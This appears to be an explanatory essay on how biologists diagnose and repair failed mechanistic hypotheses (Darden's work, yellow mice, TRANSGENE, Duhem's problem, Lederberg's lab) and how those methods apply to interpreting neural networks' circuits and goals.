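Their diagram for cystic fibrosis starts with the most common mutation among American patients. Three missing DNA bases remove one amino acid from CFTR, a protein that carries chloride across cell membranes. The protein misfolds, and cells destroy some of it and release the rest. The diagram then branches to the pancreas, the sweat glands and the lungs. All the early steps are in the colour that marks high confidence. The black boxes come late in the lung branch, because researchers disagreed about what makes the mucus thick. An improper salt balance might thicken it, or the breakdown of immune cells that arrive to fight bacteria might contribute.

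A treatment may not require filling these boxes. According to DisMech's *Cystic Fibrosis*, drugs that act on CFTR and better care have together extended median survival beyond 40 years. Replacing the faulty gene would require even less knowledge of the later steps, although gene therapy had not worked when Darden and colleagues wrote.

The project later became MecCog, a website where researchers can build and share such diagrams. Darden, Kundu and colleagues (2018), in *Harnessing formal concepts of biological mechanism to analyze human disease*, show how a diagram can help researchers choose between experiments. They examined a variant that raises the risk of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. One study had found that the variant makes a signalling protein bind less strongly to its receptor, and another that it reduces the amount of the protein without affecting binding. Either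 way, fewer pairs of protein and receptor form, and the later steps are the same. It was also unclear whether the weaker signal mainly affects immune cells or the healing of the gut wall. Darden and colleagues recommend investigating this second question because the answer would change the rest of the explanation.

Kundu, Darden and Moult (2020), in *MecCog*, drew on 26 articles to diagram another Crohn's mutation, which cuts the last 33 amino acids off a protein called NOD2. They rated their confidence in one step as only medium because the explanation relied on a complex forming, and nobody had tested how the shortened protein affects that.

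These papers show that the diagrams expose gaps, but they do not measure whether using them speeds up discovery. A separate project, DisMech, plans a related test. Its draft paper, *dismech pathograph resource* (2026), describes a collection that language-model agents help write under human curators' direction. On 29 July 2026 it covered 1,635 disorders and included 118 reusable modules and 447 explicit knowledge gaps. The test, which had no results yet, will compare reasoning about disease with and without the diagrams. The draft also reports much better evidence for the states in its diagrams than for the arrows between them, and evidence that a process occurs in a disease does not establish that it causes the next one.

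### Recurring circuits in networks

The best-known module in language models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again. At the position of "Quill", an attention head in an early layer has added the information that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with that information and makes "Quill" more likely as the next word. The added information is an activity-enabling property, because the induction head can't match the second "Ada" to that position without it. A researcher who finds an induction head can therefore reason backward to a head in an earlier layer that supplies this information.

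A circuit found for one task can help explain how a model does another. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took a circuit that other researchers had found for completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and compared it with the circuit that a version of the language model GPT-2 used to name the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model got 49.6% of the colour questions right, and making four heads behave more as they did in the first task raised this to 93.7%.

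Biologists can cite common ancestry as a reason to expect a module to recur. Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, only similar data, architecture and training. These similarities make a shared module plausible, but they are weaker grounds for expecting one than common ancestry. Models fine-tuned from the same base model do have a common ancestor, so the base model's components are a good first guess for what the fine-tuned models use.

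Researchers can also overestimate how much a familiar module explains. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ablations in 12 models to compare induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. The models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, although induction heads had seemed to explain much of it. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so a researcher who studied only the early stages might well have named the wrong module.

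### Tracing an output back

Attribution graphs apply backward chaining to a single output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. They replaced some of the model's components with an approximation built from sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

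contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to the later feature on that prompt. A researcher can work back from the output to the words of the prompt by following the largest contributions.

The graphs contain black boxes, called error nodes, for activity that the features do not reproduce. Their arrows show how strong an influence is but not what kind of operation produces it, and Darden and colleagues raise the same objection to ordinary causal graphs. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so for an induction head they can show that "Quill" was copied from earlier in the text, but not how the head found it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

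In one example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model finished the second with "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had candidate rhymes in mind before it began the second line, rather than writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They traced back to features for the rhyming sound, and they influenced both the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it.

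Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for other words in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the features act as a plan. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are not a representative sample of the method's results.

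Other models plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, they found that planning increased with size. In models that planned, a feature for "accountant" could make the model write "an" instead of "a". With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

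### Where a chain should stop

An explanation of "rabbit" can stop at several points in the chain that produced it. The plan to end with "rabbit" explains the wording of the line, the rhyming sound explains the choice of "rabbit", and the request for a couplet explains why the line had to rhyme. Darden notes that every field ends its descriptions of mechanisms at the parts and activities it treats as fundamental for its purposes. Each stopping point here suits some purpose, but none identifies a lasting goal, since even the plan to write "rabbit" has no further role once the line is finished.

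Tracing further back on the same prompt will not solve this. Every activation comes from the input and the weights, so the chain ends at the prompt, and the weights appear only in the strengths of the arrows. Yet any lasting goal depends on the weights. A researcher could trace the chain back into training to explain how the goal arose, but that would not identify what in the trained network makes it pursue the goal.

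A better approach may be to trace many of a network's outputs, from situations that require different actions, and look for what the causal chains have in common. In cystic fibrosis, a doctor who traces one lung infection back to its cause may stop at a bacterium. Tracing many infections in the same patient might lead to different bacteria, but also to the same thick mucus and the same mutation. Similarly, in CoinRun, a researcher might trace a jump over an obstacle, a pause before a moving enemy and a step back to get a better run-up. If all three chains pass through a feature that represents the end of the level, that feature is a good candidate for part of the goal. The researcher can stop at that feature, because going further back would lead only to the pixels that show the end of the level in each picture.

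A shared component could also belong to a skill rather than a goal. All three chains might pass through a feature that detects the ground, because the agent needs to find places to stand. If the researcher changes this feature so that it gives the wrong location for the ground, the agent should become clumsy wherever it is going, whereas moving the represented end of the level should make it head somewhere else but still handle obstacles well.

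## Using a failed prediction to find the faulty part of a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher edits the feature that seems to represent the end of the level so that it represents somewhere else, and the CoinRun agent behaves as before. The failed prediction depended on three claims: that the feature represents the end of the level, that the agent heads for whatever place the feature represents, and that the edit worked as intended. The researcher needs to know which claim is wrong before changing any of them.

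An anomaly is an observation that disagrees with a hypothesis's prediction. Darden compares a hypothesis that has an anomaly to a broken device. In *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution* (2009), she treats the response as diagnosis (finding the faulty component) followed by redesign (changing it so that the hypothesis makes the right prediction).

### Four kinds of anomaly

Some anomalies come from faulty data. In 1910 Raymond Pearl and Frank Surface were breeding chickens at a research station in Maine to study how they inherit barred (striped) feathers. In one cross, half the hens should have been barred, but only 4 of 23 were. Chance alone would produce a result that low less than once in 700 tries. Pearl and Surface kept their theory and mainly blamed thieves. Many of the barred hens looked like a breed that local people valued, and thieves had all summer to take them because the researchers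 couldn't record a bird until it had its adult plumage.

A special-case anomaly is a real exception with a narrow scope. Retroviruses, for example, are an exception to the sequence DNA → RNA → protein, which still holds for most genes.

A model anomaly turns out to be an example of a normal pattern that the theory left out. In Mendel's peas, one version of a gene completely masked the other, so purple-flowered hybrids produced three purple offspring for every white one. Crossing red and white snapdragons instead gives pink hybrids, which produce red, pink and white offspring in a 1:2:1 ratio. Strome, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clarifying Mendelian vs non-Mendelian inheritance* that snapdragons pass on their genes just as peas do, and only the relation between the two versions of the gene differs. Textbooks now treat this as an ordinary variation on Mendel's theory.

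The most serious anomalies overturn the theory. For example, antibodies recovered their specific binding after refolding with no antigen present, which left little of the template theory to repair.

It makes sense to consider these possibilities in order of how much a researcher would have to give up. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018) describes a five-step procedure taken from Darden. The researcher first reproduces the anomalous data, then looks for components that could be at fault, generates alternatives, and assesses them. In the last step, the researcher asks whether the best alternative changes the theory fundamentally or just adds a special case. The researcher abandons the theory only if no repair works.

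### The missing yellow mice

Darden's main example comes from the early years of genetics. Let A be the version of a gene that makes a mouse yellow and a the version that does not, with A dominant. When two Aa mice breed, half of the eggs and half of the sperm carry A. If they combine at random, the offspring should be

1 AA : 2 Aa : 1 aa

or three yellow mice for every mouse of another colour. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported a ratio of about 2.55 to 1. A third of the yellow mice should also have been AA, but Cuénot could not find a single one. Later breeders found a ratio close to 2 to 1, which is what remains if the whole AA class is missing:

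0 AA : 2 Aa : 1 aa

Geneticists proposed three repairs. Cuénot suggested that eggs and sperm do not combine at random, because an egg carrying A does not join with a sperm carrying A. Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that every egg and sperm carries a hidden version of the gene as well as an active one, so no mouse is pure. In *On a Modified Mendelian Ratio Among Yellow Mice*, Castle and Little (1910) proposed that AA embryos form normally and then die.

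Castle and Little had a good argument against Cuénot, based on the size of litters. When a yellow mouse mated with a non-yellow one, the average litter had 5.57 young. When two yellow mice mated, litters were 15.5% smaller. If a quarter of the embryos died and nothing else changed, litters should have been 25% smaller, so something was making up part of the loss. Cuénot thought that some eggs that would have become AA joined with a sperm carrying a instead. Let r be the fraction of the missing AA class that becomes Aa in this way. The ratio of yellow to non-yellow young is then (2 + r) to 1, and the litter is (3 + r)/4 of its normal size. A litter 15.5% below normal gives

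(3 + r)/4 = 0.845, so r = 0.38

and the share of yellow young should be 2.38/3.38, or about 70%. Castle and Little found that it did not exceed two thirds. On their own hypothesis, the extra young come from other fertilized eggs, which survive because the deaths leave more room in the womb. The survivors among these are yellow and non-yellow in the usual ratio of 2 to 1, so the share stays at two thirds however large the litter is.

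Cuénot's own ratio of 2.55 to 1 had fitted his hypothesis well, with r = 0.55. Repeating an experiment can therefore confirm that an anomaly is real, and the better measurement may also suggest a different repair to the hypothesis.

Darden distinguishes three ways of locating a fault. A researcher can look for the component that deals directly with the anomalous result, trace every component used to explain it, or search for unstated assumptions. Dietrich and Honenberger classify Cuénot's and Morgan's repairs as examples of the first. Both changed the account of how the two versions of a gene separate and recombine, which was the part of the theory that predicted the ratio. Castle and Little used the third when they denied that all kinds of offspring are equally likely to survive, an assumption earlier geneticists had made without stating it.

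Castle and Little were right. According to Strome and colleagues, the embryos occur in a 1:2:1 ratio, and the AA mice die in the womb. Geneticists can now observe the stages that Castle and Little had to infer. *A new mouse model of GLUT1 deficiency syndrome exhibits abnormal sleep-wake patterns* describes a mutation for which all three classes of embryo were present in the expected proportions at 13.5 days, but the class with two mutant copies had disappeared by 17.5 days. The loss therefore happens within those four days of development, not at any earlier step.

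### TRANSGENE

Darden and colleagues at Ohio State University wrote a series of programs called TRANSGENE to test whether diagnosis and redesign could work as a procedure. They represented Mendel's theory in a language that engineers had developed for describing devices such as chemical plants. Each step in a breeding experiment became a component with inputs and outputs. The later versions of the program took the parents' genes, simulated how eggs and sperm form and unite, calculated the expected offspring, and compared this prediction with the result of a real experiment. If the two disagreed, the program changed a step that might be at fault and ran the simulation again, until the prediction matched.

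Any step in a theory may itself be wrong, or something unknown may alter its inputs beforehand or its outputs afterwards. A theory with five steps therefore has 15 possible single faults and 105 possible pairs of faults, though some of these overlap because an unknown process between two steps comes after one and before the other. The first version of TRANSGENE listed the possible faults and prompted its user with questions to narrow them down.

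The second version made repairs by itself, but it chose them at random. A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let p be the fraction of eggs that carry A and q the fraction of sperm that do. The three classes of offspring then occur in the proportions

AA : Aa : aa = pq : p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) : (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p and q are both ½, this gives 1:2:1. A random search that adjusted p and q might stop at p = 0 and q = ⅔, which gives 0:2:1. But this repair implies that yellow mothers never pass on yellow, so a single cross between a yellow mother and a non-yellow father could refute it.

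The third version used the difference between the prediction and the result to guide its search. If only the AA class was missing, the program worked backwards from the offspring to the point where it had generated that class, and tried ways to eliminate it there. A different anomaly, such as 1:0:1, would have led to different changes. Darden concludes that this guided backtracking is more effective than random trial and error.

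However, the program could only adjust proportions. It could set the AA class to zero, but it could not propose that the AA mice had died, because it had no concept of death. Darden suggested giving it a library of general biological processes. An entry for disappearance might list migration, death, and digestion by something else. The program could also save each successful repair, so that it could try a lethal combination immediately the next time it encountered a 2 to 1 ratio. Both proposals would work only for causes that somebody had already thought of.

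TRANSGENE also assumed that its data were correct and that the theory could be repaired. Given Pearl and Surface's figures, it would have revised the theory of chicken genetics to explain a discrepancy caused by stolen hens. Its designers also already knew the history of the theory it was repairing. The project showed that diagnosis and redesign can be made explicit enough to run as a program, but it was a weaker test of whether they help with unsolved problems.

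### Which assumption is to blame?

Many philosophers have doubted that a failed prediction can identify the faulty part of a hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a group of assumptions together. If a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ jointly imply a prediction that turns out to be false, it follows only that H or at least one of the assumptions is false. In Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed." The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, arguing that we could keep any one of them by changing enough of the others.

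Darden thinks scientists can find faults in practice because theories have modular steps, though she concedes that they could in principle change any part of a theory. If a geneticist can examine embryos separately from eggs and sperm, a wrong prediction of the final ratio need not make every step equally doubtful. Darden and Cook also found this kind of reasoning in Joshua Lederberg's laboratory. The requirement that steps be modular resembles near decomposability, but it applies to the parts of a hypothesis instead of the parts of the system.

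Dietrich and Honenberger agree with Duhem that logic alone cannot assign the blame, and with Darden that scientists usually have more to go on than logic. They describe a case from the philosopher Elliott Sober that shows how this extra information works. A researcher expects a cell to be stained, but under the microscope it looks unstained. Either the expectation or the microscope could be wrong. The researcher is using one of two microscopes but does not know which. Suppose earlier tests on cells of known types gave these results:

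| Microscope | Stained cells that look unstained | Unstained cells that look unstained |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 98% |
| R | 14% | 99% |

With any of the microscopes, the observation is at least seven times as likely if the cell is unstained as if it is stained. The result is therefore strong evidence against the expectation, but only because somebody had tested the microscopes separately.

The researcher whose edit had no effect on the CoinRun agent could similarly start by trying the same editing method on networks with known circuits, such as those that *InterpBench* provides. If the method nearly always works there, and those networks are similar enough to the agent, the method probably didn't cause the failure.

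Dietrich and Honenberger consider Darden's approach one of the two most promising, but they point out that it may not work for theories whose parts are densely connected. They also object that it takes the anomaly as established, even though establishing one requires assumptions about the experiment that could also be wrong. Both problems apply to neural networks. For example, when later components compensate for an ablation, a correct hypothesis about the ablated part can lead to a false prediction because of the unstated assumption that the rest of the network will work as before.

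### Goal hypotheses that can run

TRANSGENE could diagnose Mendel's theory because the theory was precise enough to simulate. "The agent wants the cheese" is not, since it does not imply any particular move in a maze. A runnable hypothesis about the maze network might have three steps:

C = the position of the cheese

G = C if the cheese is close enough to the top-right corner, otherwise the corner

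move = the next step on the shortest path to G

Once "close enough" has a definite value, a program can calculate the predicted move for any maze and compare it with the agent's actual move. But the agent could make the same moves without computing C or G, so the comparison also has to include interventions inside the network.

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a way of doing this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a high-level description of a network is correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. The researcher first pairs each variable in the hypothesis with a place in the network that is supposed to hold it. For C, this might be the 11 cheese-tracking channels. The researcher then takes two mazes, a base b and a source s, and makes the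 same exchange twice. In the hypothesis, they calculate the move for b but use the value of C from s. In the network, they run b but patch in the 11 channels from s. The hypothesis passes if

move of the hypothesis on b, with C from s = move of the network on b, with the channels from s

This is called an interchange intervention. It differs from ordinary patching because the hypothesis predicts what effect each patch should have, not just that it should have one. The percentage of pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of how faithful a hypothesis is to the network.

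Researchers can also apply the test to each variable separately, which helps them find the faulty part of the hypothesis. If exchanging C produces the predicted moves but no place in the network passes the test for G, they should suspect the second step. Perhaps the network never selects a single target, and the cheese and the corner each influence every move.

A variable need not correspond to particular neurons or channels. Distributed alignment search uses training to find directions in a layer's activations where swapping values between inputs changes the network's output most nearly as the hypothesis predicts. This automates the search for where a variable is represented, but not the search for a hypothesis. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in causal abstraction, the researcher supplies the high-level model, or the proposed match between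 that model and the network, and then tests it.

### Learning from the pattern of failures

A recent method can also partly repair hypotheses. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to decide whether a statement of the form "(P and Q) or R" was true. Each of P, Q and R was either a claim that two symbols in the input were the same or a claim that they were different. The model was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues then started from a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. They found a place in a middle layer that passed the interchange test for this variable about 78% of the time.

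That score shows that something is wrong but not what. Li and colleagues therefore recorded which pairs of inputs passed in both directions, and looked for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs passed. They found two, one in which "P and Q" was always false and one in which it was always true.

This is what we should expect if the place holds only R. After an exchange, the network would combine R from the source with "P and Q" from the base, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer. The two can differ only if the inputs disagree about "P and Q" and R is false in the source. P, Q and R were each true half the time, so if they were independent, "P and Q" was true a quarter of the time. The chance of a failure is then

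(2 × ¼ × ¾) × ½ = 3/16

which means that about 81% of exchanges should pass, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. Within either group, the inputs agree about "P and Q" and no exchange should fail.

Li and colleagues then added "P and Q" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. They found a place that held it almost perfectly and an earlier place that held it only partly. Repeating the procedure at the earlier place divided the inputs according to P, which showed that "P and Q" had components of its own. After two rounds, they had recovered the whole calculation. They had also ruled out the formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which they could not have done from the model's answers alone, because that formula gives the same answer as the recovered one for every possible input.

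As in the third version of TRANSGENE, the pattern of failures guides the repair. But the method only produces groups of inputs, and somebody has to recognize what distinguishes them. This was easy in the logic task because Li and colleagues had designed the problem and could label every input with P, Q and R. If they had lacked a label for the relevant distinction, they could have grouped the inputs without being able to identify the difference, much as a program can remove the AA mice without having a concept of death.

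They also tried the method on two tasks with less artificial models. In one, the model Gemma 2 2B read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to answer a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed the test in both directions. The successful group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, matching what earlier researchers had found by hand. Li and colleagues had found where the hypothesis failed, but here they did not propose what the model does with the statements in the middle.

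The other task was about the languages spoken in different cities. Distributed alignment search had found a set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to represent a city's language, but it passed only 14.3% of tests. The successful groups were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. So the directions separated a few major languages but did not represent language in general. Descriptions of the relevant sparse autoencoder features gave only weak hints of this, but looking at the cities in each group made it obvious. A person still has to think of the better hypothesis, but grouping the failures can evidently make that much easier.

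Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. The maze hypothesis already has two variables, C and G, and errors in one could hide errors in the other.

The choice of inputs matters even more when the hypothesis is about a goal. On CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, so a false hypothesis such as "head for the coin" could get a perfect score. Li and colleagues also begin by discarding inputs on which the model fails at its task, so that they do not mistake the model's errors for errors in their interpretation. This is sensible for a logic problem, but a researcher who assumed that the agent's task was to get the coin would discard every level in which it ran past the coin, and so lose the anomalies they could have used to correct the hypothesis.

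## Listing alternatives by varying each assumption

When Li and colleagues grouped the passes and failures on their logic task, the pattern suggested the repair. Often there is no pattern to use, because an expected effect fails to appear. A researcher can then ask, for each assumption in the hypothesis, what would follow if it were wrong. Darden watched biologists do this in the spring of 1994, during five months in the laboratory of Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had also helped to create DENDRAL. Darden and Cook describe the episode and a method that Michael Cook, a researcher in the laboratory, proposed for listing the alternatives almost mechanically.

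### An effect that did not appear

Lederberg's group wanted to know whether a gene mutates more easily while a cell is transcribing it, which means copying it into RNA. During transcription an enzyme separates the two strands of the DNA, and the group suspected that a mutagen, a chemical that causes mutations, could then reach the bases more easily. They began with a sketch of the process:

DNA → open DNA → more damage → mutants → detection of the mutants

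Then they chose a real gene, inducer and mutagen. The gene was a broken copy of *lacZ*, which the bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose. A chemical called IPTG induces the bacteria to transcribe the gene, and the mutagen was another chemical, EMS. Occasionally a mutation restores the gene. Bacteria with a restored gene are easy to count because they form colonies even when lactose is their only food. If the group was right, bacteria given IPTG should have formed more of these colonies.

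Raphael Stimphil, a technician in the laboratory, found no difference. In another protocol, he starved the bacteria for four hours and used a different mutagen, DES, and IPTG raised the number of restored bacteria 1.6-fold. He could not make the effect larger, and the group's other variants gave no consistent increase. Because the starvation protocol changed both the starvation and the mutagen, its result did not show which of them mattered.

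The group could have concluded that transcription does not make genes easier to mutate. Darden thought that conclusion would have been premature, because the experiment might have been a poor test.

### The systematic scan

The laboratory often used a strategy that Lederberg called the systematic scan. The researcher starts with one approximate solution to a problem, identifies everything it treats as fixed, turns each constant into a variable, and lists the values each variable could take. The combinations form a grid. The researcher compares regions of the grid before looking at single solutions, since one objection may rule out an entire region. In the mutation experiment, EMS was one value of the variable "mutagen", and the group had considered a range of others before choosing it. They were less thorough about the gene. Lederberg thought they had "scanned in their heads" before settling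 on *lacZ*.

Lederberg explains in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* why he wanted such a strategy. He had been very lucky in his research and did not want to be "a hostage to chance". It also bothered him that biologists could have explored genetic recombination in bacteria forty years earlier.

DENDRAL could generate every structure that chemistry allows for a given set of atoms, without repeats. Two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom can form only two structures, ethanol and methyl ether, but larger molecules have far more possible structures. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had argued that searching through all possibilities is too inefficient for any real problem. Lederberg thought that a computer could handle between a million and a million million candidates if it pruned them early. For example, if a sample contains no nitrogen, the program should never generate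 a structure with nitrogen in it, because generating all such structures and removing them afterwards takes much more computation.

Few problems have rules that define every possible solution, as valence rules do for molecules. For problems without such rules, Darden describes a looser version of the method, in which the researcher asks what set the known solution belongs to and whether another member of that set would be better.

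### Cook's twelve explanations

Cook's method applies the same idea to sentences. He summarized what the group had assumed in four of them:

1. Transcription opens DNA.
2. EMS mutates DNA.
3. IPTG induces transcription.
4. EMS has better access to open DNA than to closed DNA.

The first three sentences were background knowledge and the fourth was the hypothesis. Together they predict that IPTG will increase mutation in the gene. To explain why it did not, Cook transformed each sentence in three ways. He denied it, replaced one of its factors with another, or accepted it and added a factor that cancels its effect. He borrowed the technique from a 1975 paper in which Patrick Suppes and Hermine Warren described psychological defence mechanisms as transformations of sentences. For example, "I hate my mother" might become "I love my mother" or "My mother hates me".

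Four sentences and three transformations give twelve explanations.

| Sentence | Deny it | Substitute another factor | Add a cancelling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcription opens DNA | The opening lies inside the copying enzyme, which may shield the DNA | DNA also opens and closes by itself, so genes are exposed even without transcription | Proteins bind to the exposed strands and protect them |
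| 2. EMS mutates DNA | The conditions did not let EMS have its full effect | Something else causes the mutations | Enzymes repair the damage |
| 3. IPTG induces transcription | Glucose keeps the gene inactive despite the IPTG | Something else induces transcription | EMS interferes with IPTG |
| 4. EMS has better access to open DNA | EMS has better access to closed DNA | Repair enzymes have better access to open DNA | Proteins protect the open DNA, or EMS and IPTG interact |

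Some of these alternatives were no use. The group already knew nothing else was causing the mutations, because control experiments without EMS had produced none. Cook could not make much sense of "something else induces transcription". He also thought it unlikely that EMS has better access to closed DNA, because IPTG would then have reduced the number of mutations.

However, that last entry reverses the fourth sentence rather than simply denying it. A plain denial would also allow EMS to reach open and closed DNA equally well. Equal access would fully explain the result and make the group's hypothesis false. The list of twelve therefore omits the simplest explanation because of how one person read the fourth sentence.

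The group could check other entries. Stimphil had grown the bacteria with glucose, and glucose inhibits the *lac* genes even when an inducer is present. If starving the bacteria removed this inhibition, that might explain the 1.6-fold effect, but so might the change of mutagen.

Cook listed two of the best ideas under the fourth sentence but admitted that no substitution produces them. David Thaler, another member of the group, pointed out that DNA is also open while a cell is replicating it. Replication exposes all of the DNA, so it could cause so many mutations everywhere that they would hide the effect of transcribing one gene. The loose building blocks of DNA are even more exposed. If EMS damages them before the cell builds them into its DNA, every gene should be affected equally. Thaler had asked what else in the cell the word "open" describes.

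According to Cook, the list covers the ideas from several hours of brainstorming. This is only modest evidence for the method, because he proposed it during those discussions and already knew many of the ideas the transformations were supposed to produce.

At least one kind of entry was a good guess about biology. *Spontaneous Mutations Occur More in Highly Transcribed Regions in Daphnia* (Coate, Ho and Schaack, 2026) describes two opposite effects of transcription. It exposes DNA to damage, but it also helps the cell repair it, because the copying enzyme stalls at a damaged base and attracts repair enzymes. Which effect is stronger seems to vary. Early experiments on bacteria, which also counted restored genes, found more mutation with transcription, and so did Coate and colleagues in two species of water flea. A study of fruit flies found mutations in genes as often as chance would predict,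 perhaps because the two effects cancel out. Giving up the hypothesis after one negative result would therefore have been a mistake, although these studies don't establish what happened in Lederberg's laboratory.

### Maze agents with a choice of goals

A goal hypothesis can fail in the same uninformative way when an agent does not do what its supposed goal predicts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides many such cases. Brown and Young trained image-processing networks with reinforcement learning to reach an object in a small maze. Each maze was new, and the object was in a random square. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step earned −0.1.

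The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then copied every agent eight times and trained the copies on a second object, either red or black, in any of the four shapes. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent was tested on each pair 100 times.

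These 108 agents chose between objects fairly consistently, even though nothing in their training had required such a choice. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but not always. The agent trained to reach red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained to reach red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had a much weaker preference for diamonds. Agents also kept preferences from their first stage of training. One that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature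 grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model, in which an object's value to an agent is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape:

v(object) = v(colour) + v(shape)

The probability that the agent goes to object A when object B is also in the maze is then

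P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training changes the values until the value of the goal reaches a certain level. Suppose that this level is 1, that all values start at 0, and that colours and shapes are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses then gives ½ to red and ½ to crosses. An agent that has already trained on red diamonds starts its second stage with ½ for red, so a red cross is already worth ½. The missing ½ is divided equally, which adds only ¼ to crosses.

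| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |

The table also shows why order matters when two goals share a feature. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes. Again leaving out near ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%, so the order effects are real but have little influence on overall accuracy.

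### Scanning the possible goals

The obvious hypothesis about one of these agents is that it heads for the combination of colour and shape it last trained on. A researcher could list alternatives by varying two of this hypothesis's assumptions. The agent might respond to colour alone, to shape alone, to each separately, or to the combination. Its preferences might come from the first stage of training, the last, or both. Pairing each of the four options with each of the three gives twelve hypotheses.

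A few results rule out most of the hypotheses in the grid. The four that involve only the last stage cannot explain why agents kept preferences from the first stage. The four that involve only the first stage cannot explain why agents also came to prefer features of the second goal. Of the remaining four, the colour-only hypothesis does not fit the agent trained on red crosses, and the shape-only hypothesis does not fit the agent trained on red diamonds.

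The remaining alternatives are that the agents value colour and shape separately, or that they value the combination. Brown and Young measured how far models' predictions were from what the agents did, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and a uniform guess scored 0.368. When they chose the best values for each agent's colours and shapes, the error fell to 0.125. When they gave every object its own value, so that a red cross could be worth more or less than the sum of its features, the error fell to 0.092. Separate values for colour and shape therefore account for most of the improvement over a uniform guess, but the combination may matter a little too. Some of the extra improvement could come from having more than twice as many values to adjust.

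### Twelve variants of a goal hypothesis

The scan compares values of variables that the researcher has already named. Cook's method can bring in factors from outside the grid, because it also asks what might be cancelling an effect. The obvious hypothesis about the maze agents, written as four sentences, is:

1. The agent detects the object on which it last trained.
2. It represents that object as one combination of colour and shape.
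3. It moves towards whatever matches this representation.
4. This holds whatever its earlier training was.

An agent that trained only on red crosses should then have no preference between a red diamond and a blue cross, because neither is a red cross. The agents' consistent preferences among such objects contradict this. The variants in the next table illustrate Cook's method and do not come from Brown and Young. Knowing the results made them easier to write, so they cannot show that anyone would have thought of them beforehand.

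| Sentence and change | Variant | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, deny | The agent does not detect the object | Unlikely, because agents that found objects only by wandering would not choose so consistently |
| 1, substitute | It detects something that goes with the object, such as its shape | Fits the agent that trained on red crosses |
| 1, cancel | It can detect the object, but something often hides it | Brown and Young did not test this |
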